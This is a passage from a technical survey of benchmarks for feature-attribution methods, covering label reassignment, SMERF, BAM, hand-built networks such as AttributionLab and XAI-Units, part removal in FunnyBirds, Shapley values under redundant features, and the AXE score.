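The methods that do best on their benchmark have the same limitation. In the exact-copy example, every model $aX_1 + (1-a)X_2$ has the output $X_1$. Each feature has covariance 1 with this output, so the activation pattern gives both features the same score for every value of $a$, including $a = 0$, where the model does not use $X_1$. The method can reject suppressors because it depends on the model only through its output, but for the same reason it cannot separate redundant features.

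Only some of the scores penalise an attribution for omitting part of the mask. Wilming and colleagues designed PREC90 to avoid this penalty. They choose the lowest threshold that excludes at least 90% of the pixels outside the mask, then calculate the share of pixels above the threshold that are inside the mask. Suppose a model uses half the mask, and a faithful attribution gives those pixels a positive score and all others zero. PREC90 is then 1, but AUROC is only 0.75 because the unused half of the mask ties with the background. Methods ranked similarly on both scores in the benchmark, so omissions alone don't explain the poor results.

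The *XAI-TRIS* scores differ in the same way. Importance mass accuracy does not penalize omissions at all, but Clark and colleagues concede that precision and the earth mover's distance do. The earth mover's score is one minus the average distance the attribution would have to move to match the mask, as a fraction of the longest distance in the image (about 89 pixels). Suppose a network detects only the T, and the L's position is 45 pixels away. A faithful attribution would score about 0.75, because half of it would have to move 45 pixels. An attribution that missed both shapes by 5 pixels would score about 0.94, although all of it could be outside the mask.

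Wilming and colleagues also suggest combining the two kinds of truth by keeping only features that are associated with the label and highlighted by a conventional attribution method. For a model that uses A and ignores B, this would give the right answer, A, but it would leave out any suppressor the model needs. It also requires the conventional method to be faithful, which can't be established from the mask when A and B are both inside it.

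## Forcing or measuring reliance on the planted feature

When another feature can replace the planted one, an attribution's match with the planted feature's mask doesn't show what a network uses. A benchmark designer can change the data so that only networks that use the planted feature reach high accuracy, or write the network's weights by hand so that its computation is known. The designer can also train a network in the ordinary way and measure how removing parts of the input changes its output.

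### Weakening the original features

Zhou and colleagues start with a natural dataset of two classes, such as photographs of two similar bird species. They keep each image's label with probability $r$ and switch it otherwise. They then add a manipulation that depends on the resulting label, such as a watermark on every positive image and no negative one.

At $r = 0.5$, the new labels are coin tosses, so a network that ignores the watermark will be right half the time however well it recognises birds. At $r = 0.8$, it could recognise the species perfectly and still be right only 80% of the time. In general, the expected accuracy of a network that ignores the manipulation is at most

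$$p^* = \max(r, 1-r)$$

Any network with a higher expected accuracy must therefore use the manipulation. This holds for every possible network, including those that training rarely produces.

A network could beat the limit by luck on a small test set. With $N$ test images, the probability that a network limited to $p^*$ scores $p$ or higher is at most

$$\sum_{n=\lfloor pN \rfloor}^{N} \text{Binom}(n; N, p^*)$$

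With 200 images and $r = 0.5$, the chance of reaching 60% is about 0.3%, and the chance of reaching 95% is around $10^{-44}$.

The limit on accuracy also sets a minimum for model reliance. Suppose a network has accuracy $p$, and the designer swaps the manipulated region between random images. The region no longer has any connection to the label, so accuracy can't exceed $p^*$, and the error rate is at least $1 - p^*$. Therefore

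$$MR \ge \frac{1-p^*}{1-p}$$

For a network with 95% accuracy, the minimum is 10 at $r = 0.5$ and 4 at $r = 0.8$. At $r = 1$, where the labels are unchanged, the formula gives 0, so there is no guarantee. Label reassignment therefore raises $MCR_-$ for the planted region in every model class, which retraining could not establish however often it was repeated.

#### An absent mark is evidence too

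Zhou and colleagues define a manipulation's effective region as the pixels it changes. Suppose positive images have a watermark at the top edge and negative images have one at the bottom. A network could use only the top edge and predict "negative" whenever there is no watermark there. For a negative image, a faithful attribution would then highlight the top edge, although no watermark was added there.

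The mask for every image therefore has to be the joint effective region, which combines the effective regions of all the manipulations. Clark and colleagues include both the T and the L positions in their masks for the same reason. If the mask covered only the watermark that is present, the correct attribution would count as an error.

#### What the attribution methods found

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks on pairs of easily confused bird species, with $r = 0.5$ and one of five manipulations: a watermark, blurred edges, a darker centre, a stripe of altered colours or a stripe of noise. Seventy percent of the networks reached an accuracy above 95%. A faithful attribution should put nearly all its weight inside the joint effective region. SHAP, the best of the five methods they tested, put 69% of its weight there on average, while the region covered 40% of the image. If SHAP's errors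 were spread evenly over the image, about half of its attribution would be noise.

Part of the shortfall could come from the networks. Comparing the centre of a photograph with its edges helps to tell whether someone has darkened the centre, because the whole scene might be dark. If a network makes this comparison, the edges are a suppressor, and a faithful attribution would highlight them. Zhou and colleagues say that features outside the region can't contribute to the high performance, but their accuracy limit shows only that the region is necessary for it. The objection is weaker for the watermark, which a network can recognise without using the rest of the image.

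Even for watermarks, the methods detected presence better than absence. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network searches for a watermark and predicts the negative class by default. A network must rely more on the manipulation as its accuracy rises, but they found that attribution to the manipulated region rose consistently with accuracy only for SHAP on watermarks.

A test on text gave a more extreme result. They assigned random labels to beer reviews, then replaced every article ("a", "an" or "the") with "the" in reviews labelled positive and with "a" in those labelled negative. Only the articles could predict the label, and the network was right more than 97% of the time. Some researchers interpret a network's attention weights, which set how much each word's internal representation contributes to the result, as attributions. The articles received 8.6% of the attention, barely more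 than their 7.9% share of the words. One possible reason is that each representation in this network also contains information from neighbouring words, so the network can detect an article while attending to the word beside it.

#### The cost of reassigning labels

At $r = 0.5$, the network learns to detect a watermark, and learning about birds would not improve its predictions. An attribution method that works on this network might not work on one trained for the natural task. Raising $r$ restores some of the natural task but weakens the guarantee that the network relies on the watermark. Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers use this procedure before analysing a real model, to check that their attribution method finds known features in networks that are certain to use them.

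The guarantee also applies only to the watermark region as a whole, not to each character in it. The watermark consists of "IMG" and four random digits, and a network could detect it from the "I" alone. A score that penalises omissions could then mark down an attribution for leaving out characters the network doesn't use.

### Training on every combination

Label reassignment leaves the old features in the images but makes them uninformative. In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) instead build images from scratch so that they control every object. Their benchmark, SMERF, uses black images with up to three white objects in random positions: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. The letter can be A, B or absent, and each box can be present or absent, which gives 12 combinations, called buckets.

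The designer chooses a rule, such as "the label is 1 if the large box is present", and uses it to label every bucket. A network trains on all the buckets, and the designer then measures its accuracy on new images from each bucket. Some pairs of buckets differ by a single object. If the network outputs 0 for an A with a small box, and 1 when the same image also has a large box, the large box caused the change.

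Scimeca and colleagues used diagonal data, in which colour and shape always agreed. Here the objects vary independently, so the network can't use the letter as a proxy for the large box. Checking every bucket also shows whether the network follows the rule for combinations of objects as well as single ones.

Kim and colleagues tested seven rules. Two depend on a single object, and one requires both boxes. The other four are conditional, for example "if the small box is present, the large box decides the label; otherwise the letter does". Under these four rules, the relevant objects and the mask vary from image to image.

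For the single-object rules, the networks had perfect accuracy in every bucket, and most attribution methods put, on average, more than half their weight on the relevant object. For the other five rules, accuracy was at least 90% in every bucket, but the methods did much worse. Only a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, on the rule that requires both boxes, put more than half its weight on the relevant objects in every bucket that contained both relevant and irrelevant ones.

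The methods also gave less weight to the relevant object when irrelevant ones appeared beside it. The networks' answers didn't depend on the extra objects, so this is probably a fault in the methods. Integrated Gradients highlighted essentially every object, so a user could not have worked out from its maps which rule a network followed.

#### Missing combinations

Five of the seven rules leave some buckets without a label. If the letter determines the label, for instance, an image without a letter has no correct label, so only eight buckets remain. A network could detect only the letter B and output "A" by default. It would be right in all eight buckets, but the mask would mark the letter A as relevant in half of them. Even this check can therefore miss the pitfall of default answers that Faber and colleagues describe.

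The main drawback is that the number of buckets doubles with each added object, so ten objects that can each be present or absent produce 1,024. The harder rules also needed larger networks and more data. Each conditional rule used 150,000 training images, compared with 16,000 and 24,000 for the single-object rules. The designer must also know every feature that could matter, which is possible for white shapes on a black background but not for natural photographs. When Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, the methods' scores fell further.

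### Comparing two networks

A designer may need to know only which of two networks relies more on a feature, not exactly how much either relies on it. Yang and Kim (2019) take this approach in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*. For their benchmark, BAM, they pasted cut-out objects of 10 classes into photographs of 10 kinds of scene, making 100,000 images in which each object class appears equally often with each kind of scene. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene, using the same images.

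Because objects and scenes are independent, the object network can be accurate only by using the objects. Yang and Kim confirmed that its accuracy fell to chance when they removed the objects, while the scene network's accuracy did not fall. A good attribution method should therefore give the objects more weight in the object network. Their model contrast score is the difference between the two:

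$$MCS = G(f_{\text{object}}) - G(f_{\text{scene}})$$

Here $G$ is the average attribution of the object's pixels, over images that the network classifies correctly.

A method that highlights the same object in both networks scores zero, though it might do very well against a fixed mask, as the method that always highlighted A did in the ten-network example. Grad-CAM had the highest contrast of the methods that produce heatmaps. Only TCAV, which tests whether a network is sensitive to a concept defined by example images, did better. Guided backpropagation, which had failed Adebayo and colleagues' test with random weights, produced heatmaps that changed little between networks.

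#### Varying the importance of a dog

Yang and Kim also trained ten scene networks that differed in how many scene classes contained a dog. A dog identifies the class if dogs appear only in bamboo forests, but doesn't help identify it if they appear in every class. Yang and Kim then removed the dogs from the bamboo forest images and measured the change in accuracy.

Accuracy on these images fell by 14 to 21 percentage points when dogs were in one to six of the classes, and changed by at most 2 points when they were in seven or more. Yang and Kim say the dog's importance generally decreases with the number of classes, but the results look more like two levels than a steady decline. The order of the networks within each level could be noise, so the design supports comparing the two levels better than ranking all ten networks.

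When dogs appear only in bamboo forests, the dog and the bamboo are redundant. The network still recognised 78% of the bamboo forests without a dog, compared with 97% with one. It had evidently learned to use both features to some extent, and a mask of the dog alone would not show this.

Zhou and colleagues object that such removals produce images unlike those in training, so accuracy might fall simply because the images are unfamiliar. This objection matters for the dog experiment, because the network had never seen a bamboo forest without a dog. It matters less for the comparison between object and scene networks, where we already know that the object network must use the objects because objects and scenes are independent.

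A relative comparison does not test whether a method gives the objects the right weight in either network. A method could give them far too much weight in both and still earn a positive score by giving them slightly more in the object network. Yang and Kim accept this weaker standard partly because the set of important features may not be unique.

### Networks written by hand

SMERF and BAM check trained models, whereas Zhang and colleagues avoid training in AttributionLab by setting the networks' weights by hand. In the main example, an image contains patches of several colours on a dark grey background, and the network has to identify the colour that covers the most pixels.

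The network detects a colour by checking its red, green and blue values, which are whole numbers from 0 to 255. Let $s_i(x)$ be 1 if a value $x$ is greater than $i$, and 0 if it is not. The network tests whether $x$ equals $N$ by calculating

$$t_N(x) = \max\{0,\; s_{N-1}(x) - s_N(x)\}$$

For $N = 5$ and $x = 5$, the two terms are 1 and 0, so the result is 1. Both terms are 1 for $x = 6$ and 0 for $x = 4$, so the result is 0 in both cases. Another unit adds the three results for a pixel and subtracts 2, which leaves 1 only if all three values match. The remaining layers count the matching pixels of each colour.

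Because the network counts patch pixels, removing any one of them changes a count by one, so all of them are equally relevant. A network that only had to detect whether a colour was present could ignore most of that colour's pixels. The counting task therefore removes redundancy within the mask, which none of the methods for controlling training data does.

Zhang and colleagues scored attributions by F1 and set the pass mark at 0.5. Integrated Gradients compares an input with a baseline image that represents missing information. It passed when the baseline was the true background colour (RGB 20, 20, 20) but failed with the usual black baseline, which looks almost the same. Occlusion depended on the baseline in the same way. These failures can come only from the method and its settings, whereas the designer of an ordinary benchmark could have blamed the network.

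A failure on one network refutes the claim that a method works for every network of that type, but a pass is much weaker evidence for the claim because it covers only one network. Zhang and colleagues state this limitation and present AttributionLab as a sanity check.

They also acknowledge that their network does not fully resemble a trained one. Its size is realistic, at 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, but its computation is unusual. The function $t_N$ has a sharp peak at $N$, and each pixel of a counted colour sits exactly on such a peak. The derivative is undefined there, so a gradient-based method's result depends on the convention the software uses. A trained network would rarely put all its relevant inputs at points like this.

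In XAI-Units, Lee and colleagues build smaller networks that each isolate one kind of behaviour, like a unit test. In one network, a categorical feature determines the weight of a numerical one, as when a person's age group determines how much their salary affects a credit score. In another, a categorical feature cancels the effect of a numerical one. They cite the Rashomon effect as their reason for building the networks by hand, because a ground truth from synthetic data is trustworthy only when paired with a network known to follow it.

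But a known computation doesn't always determine the right attribution. XAI-Units can build a network for any logical formula made from "and", "or" and "not", but Lee and colleagues give a ground-truth attribution for a plain "and" and a plain "or", not for formulas in general. For their image datasets, they return to a mask of the foreground and expect a good method to favour the foreground on a well-trained model. In the balanced version, every foreground appears equally often with every background and colour, so the background doesn't predict the foreground, but this doesn't show which parts of the foreground a network uses.

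### Removing a part and recording the change

A designer who wants to test ordinary trained networks can measure reliance directly. FunnyBirds, which Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth introduced in 2023, contains computer-generated birds with exchangeable parts. In the account by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, the parts are the beak, eyes, feet, tail, wings and body, and the combination of variants defines one of 50 classes. The importance of part $j$ is the change in the network's output when that part is missing:

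$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j)$$

If the score for the correct class is 0.9 with the wings and 0.3 without them, the wings have an importance of 0.6. This value holds for the network the designer is testing, even if other networks would use different parts. Retraining may change the ground truth, but the designer can measure it again.

In a natural photograph, removing a wing leaves a hole that the designer has to fill. FunnyBirds draws its scenes with a program, so it can show the background behind the wing. The training data also include birds with missing parts, so the network has learned to classify them.

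AttributionLab includes a version of its network that behaves unpredictably on colours absent from the training data. Zhang and colleagues used it to test evaluation measures that change pixels and track the effect on the output. Insertion, which adds pixels in order of their attribution, ranked the attribution methods with a rank correlation to the true ranking of 0.42 on the well-behaved network and 0.02 on the unpredictable one. For Deletion, which removes pixels in the same order, the correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.47. A measurement on unfamiliar inputs can therefore be nearly uninformative even when the tester alters the right pixels.

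#### Silhouettes, outlines and tables

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extend the procedure to three other kinds of data. For binary images, they turn the birds into white silhouettes on a black background. A few classes differ only in colour, so the number of classes falls from 50 to 47.

For time series, they trace the outline of the silhouette and record each point's distance from the centre, which gives a sequence of up to 1,251 numbers. They remove a part from the image and convert it again, keeping the original centre so that each position in the sequence refers to the same place on the bird. This keeps the distances comparable, but removing the wings changes the outline's length, so later points would apparently still shift. If so, the measured change combines the loss of the wings with the shift.

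The table has three features, each with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and the label depends on whether

$$0.5\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_1\right) + 0.25\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_2\right) + 0.125\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_3\right) > 0.6$$

Here "removing" a feature means lowering it by one step.

They tested nine methods, counting two versions of T-SHAP, which calculates Shapley values for stretches of a time series. Three of the methods are new to this comparison. RISE covers random parts of the input, DeepLIFT compares the network's activations with those for a reference input, and LORE learns simple rules from artificial neighbours of the input. The table below gives the mean similarity between each method's attributions and the measured importance, where 1 is a perfect match.

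| Method | Binary images | Time series | Tabular data |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.34 | 0.52 | – |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Gradient | 0.38 | – | 0.98 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.38 | – | 0.64 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.38 | – | 0.64 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| T-SHAP (two versions) | – | 0.39 and 0.42 | – |
| LORE | – | – | 0.78 |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that no method is reliable on all kinds of data. Their scores support caution, but some depend heavily on the choice of measure. On binary images, LIME has the lowest similarity but the highest score (0.93) on a version of AUROC. It divides the image into segments that separate the bird from the background, which gives it a high AUROC, but it distributes importance poorly among the bird's parts.

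The near-perfect result for gradients on tabular data follows almost directly from the definition of removal, because lowering a feature by 0.01 and recording the change in output gives a numerical estimate of the derivative. The other methods mostly measure the effect of larger changes. The two can differ widely in a network that computes the formula above, with $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0.5$ and $x_3 = 1$. The sine curve is flat at 1, so lowering $x_1$ or $x_3$ by 0.01 has hardly any effect, and $x_2$ gets about 97% of the importance. Yet setting $x_1$ to 0 would change the predicted class, while setting $x_2$ to 0 would not. This may be why Integrated Gradients, which measures the effect of larger changes, scores 0.64.

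KernelSHAP's score of 0.01 on time series may also reflect its settings. It treated each time step as a separate feature, and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues compared every input with a small set of typical examples to save computation.

A designer who measures reliance therefore does not have to assume what the network uses, but must decide what counts as removing a feature. The designer can state that decision openly, though different decisions favour different attribution methods.

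### Removing evidence and retraining

Retraining the network after removing the evidence also avoids unfamiliar inputs. GInX-Eval does this for graphs, and it checks the official mask by removing the official edges. If accuracy falls to chance, retraining can't find an accurate network that uses only the remaining edges, so the original network must also rely on the official ones.

If accuracy stays high, the retrained network may have switched to a redundant feature, as in the ten-network example. Zhou and colleagues point out that removal can also leave evidence behind: a photograph with a dog-shaped hole still shows that there was a dog. A fall in accuracy therefore supports the mask, but stable accuracy is not evidence against it. The test requires at least one further training run for each explanation method, and more if the designer removes different numbers of edges.

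### Two sufficient features inside one network

Measuring $g_j$ settles which network the designer is describing, but that network can also have redundancy, as when a graph contains two sufficient motifs. Suppose the network outputs 1 if object A or object B is present, and 0 if neither is. For an image with both, each object gets an importance of zero, although removing both would change the output to 0.

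Zhou and colleagues use this case to argue against tests that remove features one after another, because whichever feature is removed first looks useless. This problem can occur even if every retrained network is identical. If all ten networks in the earlier example computed "A or B", the Rashomon effect would cause no variation between them, but removing one object at a time would still give both objects a score of zero in every network.

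Shapley values deal with this by averaging over the orders in which features can arrive. If A arrives first, it raises the output from 0 to 1 and B adds nothing. If B arrives first, the credit goes to B. Each object therefore gets one half. With two objects and no output when both are absent, the formula for A is

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}[f(A) - f(\varnothing)] + \tfrac{1}{2}[f(A,B) - f(B)]$$

The table compares this network with others that also output 1 for an image with both objects and 0 for an image with neither.

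| Network computes | Change without A | Change without B | Change without both | Shapley values of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 |
| A or B | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ and ½ |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ and ½ |
| Average of A and B | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ and ½ |

Shapley values give A and B credit in the "or" network, but they give the same credit in the "and" network and the average. Users might need to know the difference. If A were a timestamp and B a tumour, the "or" network would still detect a tumour without a timestamp, but the "and" network would not.

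As with exact copies, the result also depends on how the Shapley calculation treats missing features. The version that Zhou and colleagues use gives the manipulation a share of at least $1.5 - r$ for a perfect network. At $r = 1$, if the original features also identify the label perfectly, this version splits the credit equally between them and the manipulation, whichever the network uses. To get the values in the table, a designer has to remove the objects from the network's actual input.

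Swapping regions between images can reveal reliance that deletion misses. Suppose A and B are both present in class 1 and absent in class 0. If the designer replaces A's region with the same region from a random image, the "or" network makes no mistakes on class 1, because B is still there. But half of the class 0 images receive an A, and the network puts them in class 1. The error rate rises from 0 to 25%, so the network does respond to A. Doing the same for B would also give 25%. These are averages over the dataset, though, and deletion still gives A zero importance in an image that also contains B.

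### Removing parts together

The table is a reason to record the output for every combination of present and absent parts. For two parts, a useful summary is the sum of the changes from removing each part alone, minus the change from removing both. This is −1 for "or", 1 for "and" and 0 for the average. SMERF's buckets already provide this information for its three objects, because they include each object alone and in combination.

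Testing every combination of $K$ parts takes $2^K$ versions of each image. The six parts in FunnyBirds would need 64 versions of each bird, which is manageable. Twenty regions would need more than a million, and testing every combination of individual pixels is infeasible. The designer could instead test only pairs, which takes 190 joint removals for twenty regions. But if an image contains three objects and the network outputs 1 when any of them is present, removing one or two changes nothing, so tests of single parts and pairs would miss all three.

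Sampling combinations at random, as KernelSHAP does, reduces computation but adds noise. It can also miss a rare combination that matters, just as sampling a Rashomon set can miss its extremes.

Removing several parts at once takes more computation, and it also requires the network to be trained on similar inputs, so the training data must include birds with several parts missing. When too few parts remain to identify a class, there is no correct label to train on, as with SMERF's images without a letter. Training on incomplete birds also favors learning several parts that are each enough to identify the class, since any one of them might be absent. The training that makes removals valid may therefore encourage redundancy that single removals can't detect.

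After making the joint measurements, a designer still has to turn them into a reference for scoring. One number per part can't distinguish "or" from "and", but a list of the smallest sets of parts that preserve the output can. The list would be {A} and {B} for "or", and {A, B} for "and". The designer could then score explanations with GraphXAI's method, which accepts any of several masks. Because the list would come from the tested network, it would contain only {A} if the network used only A, and an explanation that highlighted B would fail.

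### Scoring an explanation without a mask

*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score, AXE, that avoids both masks and removals. AXE takes the features that an explanation ranks highest for one input and finds the data points most similar to the input on those features alone. It then checks whether the model's predictions for these neighbours match its prediction for the input. This is repeated for different numbers of features, and the results are averaged.

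AXE needs only real data points and the model's predictions for them, so unfamiliar inputs are not a problem. An explanation that highlights random noise would score badly, because neighbours with similar noise would have varied predictions. Rawal and colleagues also use the score to detect explanations that make a biased model look fair.

The procedure assumes that the model relies on the features that predict its output, but this assumption fails when features are redundant. If B is an exact copy of A and the model uses only A, the nearest neighbours are the same on B as on A, so an explanation that highlights B gets the same score as the correct one. To tell the two explanations apart, the designer needs the model's predictions for inputs on which A and B differ.
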